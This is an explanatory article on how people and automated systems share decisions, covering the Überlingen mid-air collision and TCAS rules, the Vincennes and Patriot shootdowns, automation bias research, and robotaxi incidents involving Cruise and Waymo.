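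Investigators could not determine why the captain chose the controller's instruction. They suggested that he trusted air traffic control, had reservations about TCAS, or didn't know it well enough to realise that the other crew would normally be getting the opposite advice. They thought the crew would probably have followed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first. The 757's crew reported their descent 13 seconds before impact, but the report was hard to make out and none of the Tupolev's crew reacted to it.

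The 757's crew followed the TCAS advisory within the time the system allows. They reported the descent 23 seconds after the advisory began. The BFU considered this generally too long, but the radio channel had been busy and this was the crew's first opportunity to report.

The controller could not see the TCAS advice. His radar picture updated every 12 seconds. At 21:35:12, it showed the 757 only 100 feet below its assigned height, which was within tolerance. The descent became visible only at 21:35:24. By then he had turned to another screen to deal with an Airbus, whose radio call overlapped the 757's report. As far as he knew, the Tupolev was descending away from an aircraft that was still level.

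### One controller and a reduced system

Two controllers were on duty that night, but one had gone to rest in a lounge at about 21:15, a practice management had tolerated for years. The other had to cover all of Zurich's airspace, and then also guide a delayed Airbus into Friedrichshafen. He worked at two neighbouring desks with separate radio frequencies and had to move between them to talk to the different aircraft.

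Technicians were also modifying the computer system:

- **The conflict alert:** The radar system was in a reduced mode without its visual warning of conflicts. This would have alerted the controller about two and a half minutes before the collision. A separate audible alert sounded at 21:35:00, but nobody in the room heard it.
- **The telephones:** The direct lines to neighbouring centres were off, and a fault in the backup system kept him from reaching Friedrichshafen. His repeated attempts took up time and attention.
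- **The neighbouring centre:** Controllers in Karlsruhe received a conflict alert at 21:33:24, just over two minutes before the collision. They tried 11 times to telephone Zurich and never got through.

The controller needed to start the Tupolev's descent by 21:33:49, a minute earlier than he did, to keep the aircraft properly separated. The BFU thought one controller could in principle have handled three aircraft safely. But he had to notice every conflict himself, because the second controller was out of earshot and the visual alert was off. Nobody had told him that an extra system manager was in the room to help during the technical work.

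The same controller had already let two aircraft get too close in May 2001, while working without a second controller to check the traffic. Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic company, responded by adding a distance scale to its radar screens, but the reduced mode removed the scale too. BFU did not think the two events cast doubt on his general competence. Skyguide accepted the criticism of its training and safety management, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*.

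### Rules that pointed both ways

The airline's manual gave the Tupolev captain conflicting guidance. One sentence prohibited manoeuvres contrary to TCAS advice, and read alone it makes his choice a plain breach of procedure. But the manual also described air traffic control as the most important means of avoiding collisions and TCAS as an additional one, and one of its tables listed the response to "climb, climb" as a recommendation.

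International guidance was no clearer. ICAO's procedures said TCAS was there to "assist" pilots, who kept "full authority" to choose how to resolve a conflict. Another ICAO document warned that pilots must avoid manoeuvres opposite to TCAS advice, but it contained mainly technical specifications. The manufacturer's guide described TCAS as a "backup" to air traffic control, which a pilot could take to mean that the controller took priority, but it also told pilots to follow TCAS when the two conflicted.

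Europe's Joint Aviation Authorities had already advised pilots, in a training leaflet of October 1998, to follow TCAS if it contradicted a controller. The leaflet had no legal force for either aircraft, because neither operator's country was a member.

The crews had also trained differently. The 757's pilots had practised responding to TCAS in a simulator. The Tupolev's pilots had taken a theoretical course and practised in a parked aircraft, because their airline had no simulator with TCAS. BFU listed the poor integration of TCAS into aviation, including incomplete and partly contradictory rules, as a systemic cause of the accident. The immediate causes were the controller's late instruction and the crew's descent against the TCAS advice.

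### The near-collision in Japan 17 months earlier

On 31 January 2001, a trainee controller in Tokyo meant to tell a Japan Airlines DC-10 to descend, but gave the instruction to a Japan Airlines Boeing 747. TCAS advised the 747 to climb and the DC-10 to descend. The 747's captain kept following the controller while the DC-10's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. They narrowly missed each other, and about 100 people on the 747 were hurt when it dived.

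The Tokyo controller instructed the wrong aircraft, and the Zurich controller chose a sensible aircraft but instructed it too late. In both events, one crew then obeyed the controller and the other obeyed TCAS.

More aircraft carried TCAS by the time of the second event. Europe's transition period for fitting it ended on 31 March 2001 and the last exemptions expired on 30 September, after which large airliners could not use European airspace without it. That October, the FAA published guidance telling pilots to respond to TCAS advice immediately, with few exceptions, and the 757's operator based its training on this guidance. But ICAO's procedures still left the choice to the pilot, and the rules about when to obey TCAS still varied between countries and airlines. The system for sending TCAS advice to controllers was not in use, and the software still had a weakness that both events exposed.

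### Why TCAS now takes precedence

ICAO has since accepted that crews should follow TCAS rather than a controller, as Code7700's *case study dhl 611 & bashkirskie avialinii 2937* notes. A rule to follow the controller instead would have been equally clear but much worse.

A rule that put controllers' instructions ahead of TCAS might not have prevented the collision, because the controller gave the 757 no new instruction and its crew could still have followed TCAS. A stricter rule that kept the 757 at the height the controller had last approved would have prevented it, because he had finally noticed the conflict and moved the Tupolev. But when a controller misses a conflict altogether, the stricter rule would keep both aircraft on course for a collision and make TCAS useless.

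TCAS also has better information at close range. It updates its estimate every second, while Zurich's radar picture updated every 12 seconds, and it coordinates its advice with the other aircraft. The BFU argued that a pilot has no better basis for a decision in those seconds, and that the system makes sense only if crews everywhere follow its advice.

TCAS can still be wrong. It can't detect an aircraft without a working transponder, and it depends on the altitude that the other aircraft reports. The FAA says its safety studies found that TCAS would cause some near-collisions, but that the total would be less than a tenth of the number without it. These results come from models and depend on pilots responding as intended.

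The rule also does not help near the ground, where descending could be more dangerous than the other aircraft. TCAS stops giving "descend" advice below about 1,100 feet and all climb or descent advice below about 1,000. The airliner and Army helicopter that collided near Washington in January 2025 were a few hundred feet up, too low for TCAS to give either kind of advice.

### Reversing the advice when one crew does not comply

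Once the Tupolev was descending, TCAS could in theory have swapped the advice, telling the 757 to climb and the Tupolev to continue down. Both aircraft had version 7 of the software, which allowed this, but only if:

- at least nine seconds had passed since the first advice, and at least four remained before the predicted collision;
- the new directions would produce a larger vertical gap than the original ones, and more than 100 feet;
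- the aircraft were already more than 100 feet apart in the new direction.

The designers set these conditions to prevent frequent reversals, which would have undermined crews' trust. But at Überlingen the aircraft were descending at similar rates, and eight seconds before impact they were still less than 100 feet apart vertically. They never got far enough apart in height to justify a reversal, so TCAS continued to strengthen its original advice. The 757's crew descended faster in response and stayed level with the Tupolev.

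Version 7.1 added logic that recognises this "vertical chase", in which two aircraft at nearly the same height climb or descend together. The FAA attributes the change to the Japanese event and Überlingen. According to an FAA presentation, the standard for version 7.1 was ready in June 2008, and ICAO's deadlines were January 2014 for new installations and January 2017 for existing ones. Europe required version 7.1 from December 2015, more than 13 years after the Überlingen collision.

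With the new logic, avoiding a collision depends less on both crews obeying, but the crew that obeys has a harder task. In the last seconds, the 757's pilots would have had to stop a descent of more than 2,000 feet per minute and climb. The system allows only one such reversal per encounter, so it can't adjust again if the other crew then changes its mind.

### How often pilots comply

Pilots' inconsistent responses to TCAS II advisories have influenced the software's design. In the early 1990s, version 6.04a sometimes instructed a descending aircraft to climb, or a climbing one to descend. The FAA reports that pilots did not follow most initial advisories that reversed their vertical direction, and that controllers found it disruptive when pilots did follow them. So when both aircraft were probably about to level off anyway, version 7.0 often began with a milder instruction to limit the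 rate of climb or descent.

The milder instruction, "adjust vertical speed, adjust", caused a different problem. The correct response was always to slow the climb or descent, but *TCAS II version 7.1* reports that monitoring in Europe found many cases in which pilots did the opposite. Version 7.1 of the system replaced the phrase with "level off, level off", which names the action.

Neither finding gives an overall compliance rate, because each concerns one type of advice. Some refusals may have been reasonable, because the 2001 American guidance allowed a crew to disregard the advice if they had definitely seen the other aircraft and could stay clear of it. Pilots may also hesitate because of the controller's clearance or because they fear scrutiny afterwards, according to guidance quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation.

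### Should controllers see the advice?

TCAS can already transmit its advice to the ground. It sends a report in response to a request from a suitable radar, and from version 7.0 it also broadcasts the advice when it first appears and every eight seconds after that. In 2002, this link was not active, so a controller learned of the advice only if the pilots reported it and he heard them.

The argument for displaying TCAS advice to controllers is that pilots are least able to talk when they are responding to an alert. ICAO's rules in 2002 barred controllers from changing an aircraft's path once its pilot had reported a TCAS manoeuvre, but this did not help a controller who had missed the report. The rules also ended the controller's responsibility for separating an aircraft as soon as it left its clearance to follow the advice, even if the controller did not know it had done so.

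Displaying the TCAS advice on the controller's screen could not have prevented his first instruction, because the advice was issued just as he finished giving it, but it might have stopped him from repeating the instruction. Zurich's screen was due to refresh at about 21:35:00, only three seconds before he did so. If the advice had appeared then and he had read it immediately, he could have kept silent or told the Tupolev to follow TCAS. If it had appeared one refresh later, it would have come after the second instruction.

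One argument against a display is delay. Another is that the label shows what TCAS advised, which may not be what the crew are doing. At Überlingen, it would have read "climb" beside an aircraft that was descending. A controller who believed the label would have thought the aircraft was climbing, and one who noticed the discrepancy might have felt obliged to intervene, giving a third instruction to a crew who already had two. A display would therefore need a rule for whether controllers should act on the label or wait for the pilot to speak.

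## Target-identification systems and crews with seconds to decide

Air-defence crews, like air traffic controllers, rely on labels beside aircraft on a screen. A controller who doubts a label can usually ask the pilot, but an air-defence crew may get no answer and may have only a minute to decide whether to fire a missile at the aircraft.

Radar detects an object, and a computer joins successive detections into a track, a moving symbol with its own number, position, speed and height. In the US Army's ground-based Patriot missile system, the computer then proposes an identity for the track by comparing it with stored criteria. On the US Navy's Aegis warships in 1988, the computer supplied the measurements and people decided what the aircraft was. Normally a crew member then authorises the shot or holds fire, although Patriot can also fire automatically.

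Crews rely heavily on a system called identification friend or foe (IFF). The ship or battery sends a radio query, and a transponder on the aircraft replies with a code. A correct reply to an encrypted query is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because the transponder may be broken. The person who decides whether to fire may receive only a label such as "F-14", without the evidence behind it or any sign of how doubtful that evidence was.

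### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian Airbus A300 over the Persian Gulf while fighting Iranian gunboats, killing all 290 people on board the airliner. The plane had taken off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that fighters also used, and was in the air for about seven minutes. Its normal route to Dubai took it towards the ship. The official account is the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), a Navy inquiry with comments by two senior commanders.

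Orders in force in the Gulf required crews to identify every track from Iran as "unknown assumed enemy", so the ship's crew first gave the airliner that label based only on its origin. About three minutes after take-off, the ship's identification supervisor reported an IFF reply in Mode 2, a military mode, with a code that intelligence had linked to Iranian F-14 fighters. The airliner was actually replying in Mode 3, which both civil and military aircraft use.

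The supervisor's IFF set queried only a limited area, which did not follow the selected aircraft. The inquiry found that he had selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds, while the set went on querying the airfield. A military aircraft on the ground could have sent the reply, and atmospheric conditions that day could have carried it to the ship, but nobody could confirm the source.

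The report of an F-14 went out over the ship's internal voice circuits, and another operator tagged the track "F-14" on the large display. One officer stood up and told the captain, Will Rogers, that the track was a "possible COMAIR", or commercial aircraft. Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him. A minute later, the crew was still addressing radio warnings to an "Iranian F-14".

### A track number with a new owner

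The *Vincennes* shared its tracks with other ships over a data link. Each track had a four-digit number, so that everyone could refer to the same aircraft. The inquiry's reconstruction from the ship's data tapes shows how the airliner's number changed:

1. The *Vincennes* reported the airliner as track 4474.
2. The frigate USS *Sides* had detected it too, and reported it as 4131. The *Vincennes*' computer worked out that both numbers belonged to one aircraft, kept 4131 and dropped 4474.
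3. About three minutes later, the British destroyer HMS *Manchester* joined the link and reported a friendly strike aircraft, more than 100 miles away, as 4474.

The account of what happened next comes mainly from the captain, Rogers. *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (Dotterway, 1992), a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, drew partly on interviews with him. Rogers said that when the airliner was about 20 nautical miles away, he asked, "What is 4474 doing?" An operator typed in the number and got the data for the other aircraft, a US Navy A-6 descending at 459 knots. Nothing had alerted the operators that the number had changed. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* presents much the same exchange as established fact.

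The Navy's inquiry did not confirm Rogers's account. Its timeline includes neither the question nor the answer he described, and it concluded that a "track crossover" had not occurred, because track number 4131 never referred to two aircraft at once. That conclusion does not contradict Rogers, whose account is about people who kept using track number 4474.

The tapes give him some support. In the minute when the airliner passed the 20-mile point, someone at a fire-control console selected the new track 4474 for five seconds. This was an A-6 110 nautical miles away, flying at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. Crew members later recalled the supposed F-14 flying at 445 or 450 knots, although the airliner never exceeded 385 before the missile launch. One remembered it reaching 12,000 feet before it started down, at a time when the airliner was still at 8,400. A reading of 11,900 feet for the A-6, followed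 by a correct reading of 10,000 for the airliner, would have sounded like a single aircraft descending.

This makes the mix-up plausible, but the tapes don't show what the operator said or who heard it. The consoles of the captain and his two main advisers left no usable record. Rogers also had an interest in an explanation that put less blame on his crew.

A shared name is part of common ground, and here the computer changed the airliner's track number while people went on using the old one. The tactical information coordinator, whose job included keeping the others informed about tracks, recalled noticing the new number when the airliner was still more than 30 miles away. If nobody told Rogers, he had no reason to ask whether the number had changed. Reusing the old number made this worse, because the computer answered a query about 4474 with correct data on a different aircraft. Had 4474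 stayed out of use, the query would have found no track and the operator would have known something was wrong.

### Climbing or descending

The inquiry compared the recorded heights with what the crew remembered:

| Time (UTC) | Distance from ship | Recorded height | What a crew member recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:52 | 25 nautical miles | 8,400 ft | 12,000 ft, its greatest height |
| 06:52 | 20 | 10,000 ft | Height decreasing |
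| 06:53 | 15 | 11,000 ft | 7,700 ft |
| 06:54 | 12 | 12,370 ft | Hearing that it had dropped 5,000 to 6,000 ft |
| 06:54:22, first missile launched | 10 | 12,950 ft | 7,800 ft |

The airliner climbed throughout. According to the inquiry, the captain received correct altitudes until the plane was about 15 miles away. Then the tactical information coordinator began to report that it was descending, although his own console showed it climbing. He repeated this at every gap in the conversation, and by the end he was reportedly shouting.

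Medical officers who advised the inquiry suggested "scenario fulfillment", meaning that once the crewman reading out the data was convinced that an F-14 was attacking, he may have unconsciously distorted the data to fit that belief. The inquiry also offered a simpler possibility, that others mistook the distances he read out for altitudes, or that he confused the two himself. As the airliner came from 15 miles to 10, a listener could have taken the falling distances for a descent from 15,000 feet to 10,000.

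The crew's memories don't show which explanation is right, because some of those memories were of later events. One man recalled an altitude of 7,800 feet at six miles, which was the height of the falling wreckage 33 seconds after the first missile hit.

The two commanders who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about how much the reports of a descent mattered. The head of US Central Command thought the last one "may have been pivotal". The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought it was probably not decisive, because the aircraft was still approaching and had not answered any warnings. He argued that even without the F-14 report, the track would have kept its original label and the crew would have treated it the same way.

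Rogers had little time to check. He had planned to fire at 20 nautical miles but held off, and he thought his defences would be less effective inside 10. At 380 knots, an aircraft covers the 10 miles between those points in about 95 seconds. He turned the firing key 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent. He had been directing the fight against the gunboats and relied on his air-warfare officer, who passed on the reports without looking at the height on his own console.

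The captain of the *Sides*, about 18 miles away, had noted the aircraft's altitude as 11,000 feet and judged that it was no threat. He did not say so over the radio, because he assumed that the *Vincennes*' radar gave its crew a better picture, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command. Two of his own crew had identified the aircraft as a civilian flight and said they had reported it, but the officer they named did not remember hearing them. Rogers did not know this information existed, so he depended on someone volunteering it.

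### Two allied aircraft in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait late on 22 March 2003 (UTC). The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry.

As the Tornado began its descent, a symbol on the Patriot crew's radar display indicated that an anti-radiation missile was coming straight at them. These missiles home in on radar transmissions, so the crew believed they were the target. They queried the track by IFF, received no reply and fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

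The descending Tornado got this label because it met criteria that covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The British board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. One criterion was the lack of an IFF reply, so when the crew checked for a reply themselves, they were largely repeating a test that the track had already failed. The *Royal Majesty*'s position alarm had a similar weakness.

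The Tornado did not answer IFF queries because its IFF system had a fault, probably a power failure that produced no warning in the cockpit. Ground staff had tested the system before the engines started, but investigators found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the flight. A procedure existed for aircraft without working IFF, but the airmen didn't know they needed it.

The battery also had poor communications. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. It had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used, and the board suspected that poor communications were part of the reason. The board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, although loading them could not have helped if the Tornado's transponder had no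 power. A wider picture of air traffic would have been more useful, because it could have shown a friendly aircraft returning home.

The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and they had practised recognising threats in general rather than spotting false alarms. If they had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command concluded the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules.

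On 2 April, another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* lists his death among these incidents. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. The public summary of its report indicates that the system mistook one of the two aircraft, which must have been the F/A-18, for a ballistic missile, but it does not give the sequence of events.

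Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, gives one account in his book *Army of None* (2018). After the loss of the Tornado, batteries kept their launchers on standby. When a ballistic missile appeared on the display, a commander told the battery to bring its launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare. But the battery's computer was set to fire automatically, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. If this account is right, nobody decided to shoot at that moment, and the order was a mode error like those in the cockpit.

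### Why a rare error matters so much

The Defense Science Board counted 41,000 coalition flights in the 30 days of the war and nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles. With so many more friendly aircraft than missiles, even a very accurate classifier would produce a lot of false alarms in proportion to real ones:

share of hostile labels that are false = *F* × *e* ÷ (*F* × *e* + *H* × *d*)

Suppose that a system tracks 41,000 friendly flights and nine real missiles. If it detects every missile and mislabels only one flight in 10,000 as a missile, it gives nine correct warnings and an average of 4.1 false ones, so 31 per cent of its warnings are false. In the 2003 Iraq War, Patriot batteries engaged nine missiles and fired at two friendly aircraft, so 18 per cent of these engagements were mistakes.

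This is only a rough model, because many flights never came near a battery and others passed several. But it shows why "trust the system" was poor advice in these conditions. The board thought the largely automatic design suited heavy missile attacks, in which most fast incoming tracks would be hostile, but suited this war poorly.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's answer over other evidence. It can lead people to miss a problem because the machine did not report it, or to follow a wrong instruction from the machine even though better information is available.

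In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested how people respond when an automated aid misses an event or gives wrong advice. Eighty students monitored gauges that were always correct during a simulated flying task. Half also had a computer aid, which they knew was imperfect. When the aid failed to report an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for those without it. When the aid's recommendation contradicted the gauges, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time.

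Students have less at stake than a missile crew, but a 1998 simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had found a similar effect in airline pilots. Pilots who received a false engine-fire message shut the engine down, and about two-thirds later remembered at least one confirming sign that was never there. Some of the *Vincennes* crew's memories of a descending aircraft may have formed in a similar way.

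More recent evidence comes from medicine. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 preprint, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors a chatbot's advice on six written cases. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored about 73 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85 for the others, even though all 44 had been trained to use such tools critically. The doctors had much longer than a minute per case, so a shortage of time can't be the whole explanation for automation bias.

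The decision to fire on the Tornado fits the definition fairly well, although the crew had little other evidence to favour. The *Vincennes* case fits it badly, because the ship's computer had the aircraft's correct height throughout and the captain acted on what people told him instead. The investigators thought he might not have fired if he had relied on the computer alone. The identification supervisor did trust a code on his screen too readily, but after that the crew relied mostly on what they told one another.

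### Display, training, doctrine or stress

Display problems contributed most clearly on the *Vincennes*. The large screens could not show height, the IFF set could query one place while the operator watched an aircraft somewhere else, and the track number changed without an alert. The inquiry recommended fixing the first two problems. The Chairman also wanted the screens to show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending, which would have let everyone see the disputed fact. In 2003, the Patriot display showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, and the Defense Science Board included displays in its list of needed changes.

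Evidence that poor training contributed is stronger for the Patriot crews than for the crew of the *Vincennes*. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, a psychologist who led US Army research on the human side of the 2003 shootdowns, argues that the Army had automated much of the crew's work without considering how this would affect the people left to supervise it. Tests before the war had already revealed misclassified tracks, but crews practised fixed drills, which did not give them the expertise to recognise when the computer was wrong. The *Vincennes* inquiry judged the crew adequately trained overall, but the officer coordinating air defence was inexperienced in the post. In the last minute he pressed "engage" four times when the system was prompting him to select a weapon.

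Doctrine, the standing rules for labelling and firing, affected both the *Vincennes* and Tornado shootdowns. In the Gulf, an aircraft from Iran was assumed to be an enemy until something proved otherwise, a rule that Central Command ordered corrected after the shootdown. In Kuwait, the rules allowed a battery to fire in self-defence based on classification criteria that a friendly aircraft could meet. Better displays would have done little to protect the Tornado if the battery crew were still instructed to engage early.

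Stress has the weakest support as a general explanation. It is plausible on the *Vincennes*, where guns were firing, a hard turn at 30 knots threw equipment around, and the lights on the displays flickered. But the main evidence for it is that people reported events that don't match the tapes, and confusion over the track number could account for some of those reports. Dotterway concluded that stress mattered less than the inquiry had thought, and the British board did not list it among the factors in the loss of the Tornado. The Pentagon did act on it in 1988, planning psychological testing of Aegis operators as well as changes to their displays, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

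The remedy depends on which explanation is chosen. The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control over Patriot, which would have helped the F/A-18 if the battery that shot it down really fired automatically. But on the *Vincennes*, people controlled every step from identification to firing, and they still shot down an airliner that their equipment was tracking correctly. Hawley argues that human control works only if the people exercising it are expert enough to question the label. They also need evidence that did not go into the label, and enough time to look at it. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute, and they couldn't reach the network that held the evidence they needed.

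## Driverless vehicles among police, firefighters and other road users

Robotaxis, the driverless taxis that Waymo runs in US cities and Cruise used to run, carry only passengers and sometimes travel empty. The Uber car in Tempe had an operator who could brake, although she wasn't watching the road. A police officer who wants a robotaxi out of the way has no driver to ask, whereas the Patriot crew could at least query the aircraft on their screen. The officer, the ambulance crew behind the car and the pedestrian in front of it are all peers of the car, because what they do depends on what it does.

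### What a driver does besides driving

Drivers and the people around them exchange a lot of information without any equipment. A pedestrian looks at the driver to check that he has seen her. A firefighter holds up a hand to stop one car and waves another across the centre line. If that doesn't work, the firefighter shouts, and the driver nods or asks what he means. A driver who is blocking a fire engine can simply reverse.

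Communication between officers and driverless cars matters most in an emergency, because officers may suspend the usual rules. They may decide on the spot that cars should pass a red light or reverse up a one-way street.

| What a driver provides | What replaces it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Eye contact | Sensors that track people, and software that predicts where they will go | The pedestrian can't tell what the software has predicted |
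| Response to hand signals | Software that recognises gestures, flares and cones | The scene may not look like anything the software can interpret |
| Response to spoken orders | An audio link to a remote worker | It needs a working network and a free worker |
| Someone to move the car | Remote guidance, company staff nearby, or an officer who gets in and drives | It can take minutes, or take an officer away from the emergency |

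### How a request reaches a remote worker

In remote assistance, staff at a distant centre help a car that otherwise drives itself. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, places Cruise's centre in Arizona, perhaps 700 or 800 miles from San Francisco, with contractors as its staff. Such workers don't normally steer. Waymo explained in *Fleet response*, a 2024 blog post, that its staff answer questions and can suggest a path, while the car's software stays in control. A typical request goes through these steps:

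1. The car reaches something its software can't settle, such as a lane that may be closed. It slows or stops, and sends a request with live camera views.
2. The request waits until a worker is free.
3. The worker looks at the scene and answers the question or proposes a route.
4. The car receives the reply, combines it with its own sensor data, and then moves or stays where it is.

The worker needs time to understand an unfamiliar scene, much like a driver who takes over from automation. This delay is less dangerous than the one in Tempe because a stationary car won't run into anyone while it waits, but it does hold up everyone behind the car.

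Police and firefighters can reach the company operating a driverless car by telephone or through the car's audio link. Otherwise, the company's workers step in only when the car sends a request for help. If the software misinterprets a situation without flagging any uncertainty, the car may act before a worker has seen the problem.

### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a Cruise car with nobody on board ran over a woman in San Francisco and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise (2024) published two investigations it had commissioned, a review of its dealings with regulators by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and an analysis of the crash by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, combined their findings into a single timeline.

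The woman was crossing against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She passed through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the next one, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. A Nissan driver hit her there without braking, then fled.

| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman enters the crossing; the Cruise car is accelerating at about 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves its lane; it has reached about 13.5 mph |
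| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it |
| −0.25 | The software sends commands to brake and steer away |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph, and the software registers a side impact |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | It starts moving again to pull over |
| within 5 | Remote workers connect while it is still pulling over |
| 5.8 | A mismatch in wheel speeds triggers a stop |
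| 8.8 | The car comes to rest |

The software had predicted that the woman would be out of the way before the car arrived, so the car accelerated the whole time she was in its lane. The software also predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but did not account for how a collision would affect the car's route.

Whether the car could have avoided hitting her is disputed. Exponent thought the impact might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan collision, but the recorded speeds make that doubtful. The car travelled about 23 metres between the two impacts, and hard braking at about 7 metres per second squared would have stopped it in roughly five metres. The second impact would therefore have been unavoidable only if the car took more than two seconds to begin braking, which is normal for a person surprised at night but long for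 a computer. If the car had reacted only when she landed in its lane, it would have needed to brake hard within about 0.2 seconds to avoid her.

The cause of the dragging is clearer. The software worked out where an impact happened from the tracks of nearby objects just before it. The woman was so close to the bumper that the car's body hid most of her from its lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane, was in view, so the software placed her at the side of the car.

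Cruise had programmed the car to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision like this one. After a side impact, it was to pull over into the outermost lane and reach a "minimal risk condition", meaning a stable stop away from traffic. The car mistook the collision for a side impact. It was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software rejected the position and moved the car forward. If the car had located the impact correctly or the map had been right, it would probably have stayed where it was.

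Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. Koopman calls the problem a functional insufficiency, which in safety engineering means that the system works as specified but the specification isn't good enough. The cockpit systems that Woods and Sarter studied often had the same weakness.

The car moved off a twentieth of a second after it stopped, so the remote workers had no chance to intervene. Koopman recommends that a car wait briefly for remote assistance after a collision. He suggests that Cruise may have designed the car to clear the road quickly because people had criticised its vehicles for blocking streets. But waiting a few seconds after a collision barely delays other traffic. Exponent acknowledged that an attentive human driver would have investigated before driving on.

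The remote link helped once emergency responders arrived, about eight minutes after the crash. They used it to ask that the car stay still while they freed the woman.

### What Cruise told regulators

Information about the dragging spread slowly inside Cruise. In notes from an internal interview, one remote worker said you could "see and hear the bumps", and another had noticed the car pulling over. Neither gave Quinn Emanuel an interview, so how much they understood at the time remains unclear. Cruise's incident team in San Francisco first classified the crash as minor, based on the remote centre's description. A bystander called the emergency services, and Koopman found no sign that anyone at Cruise or its contractors did.

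At 3:45 the next morning, an engineer who had examined the remote centre's data told colleagues that the car had moved with the woman underneath. More than 100 employees knew this before the company met regulators that day. Employees planned to play a 45-second video that showed the dragging and answer questions about it. In three of the meetings, poor internet connections probably kept officials from seeing the video properly. These included the meetings with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues permits for driverless cars. The officials asked nothing about the dragging, and Cruise's employees didn't mention it.

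Cruise's employees may have taken the officials' silence as confirmation, as in the Fundamental Common Ground Breakdown. But some worried at the time that the regulators had not understood, and nobody corrected the misunderstanding. San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials saw the same video play without interruption and asked about the dragging.

NHTSA's *Consent Order* (2024) records that Cruise's one-day and ten-day written reports both left out the dragging, although the form called for details of what happened after the crash. A bad connection can't explain these omissions. Cruise had sent NHTSA the full video on the first day, but did not describe the dragging in a report until 3 November, after California had suspended Cruise's permits.

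Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators. Smith (2024) points out that the firm's clients included Cruise and its owner, General Motors, and that the firm did not interview the regulators. Cruise later accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. The US Attorney's Office for Northern California announced the agreement (*Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). Cruise paid a $500,000 criminal fine and, under the consent order, a $1.5 million civil penalty. Its admission is stronger evidence about the written reports than the law firm's finding.

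### The San Francisco power cut

Waymo's cars had a different problem on 20 December 2025, when they sent too many requests at once during a power cut in San Francisco. The power cut affected as many as 130,000 customers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025), and traffic lights went dark at major junctions. Videos showed Waymo cars stopped in the street with their hazard lights flashing.

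When traffic signals are out, drivers treat the junction as a four-way stop and often look at one another to settle who goes next. Waymo's cars follow the same rule but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but that a spike in requests created a backlog. Some replies came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

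A simple queue shows how quickly this can happen. If cars send *r* requests a minute and staff can answer *s*, with *r* larger than *s*, then after *t* minutes:

backlog = (*r* − *s*) × *t*

waiting time for a new request = backlog ÷ *s*

As an illustration, suppose that staff can answer 10 requests a minute, which is enough on a normal day, and the cars begin to send 15. After 20 minutes, 100 cars are waiting and a new request waits 10 minutes for a worker. A stationary car sends few new requests, which slows the growth of the queue, but it holds up the traffic behind it.

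Waymo announced shortly after 7 p.m. that it had suspended its service, and it had cars back on the road on Sunday afternoon, according to Mission Local (2025). Smart Cities Dive reports that during the blackout the company told the cars to pull over and park, then returned them to depots in waves. Waymo has since begun updating its software to give the cars more information about regional power cuts. This should reduce requests if the cars can use the information to cross a dark junction without sending one.

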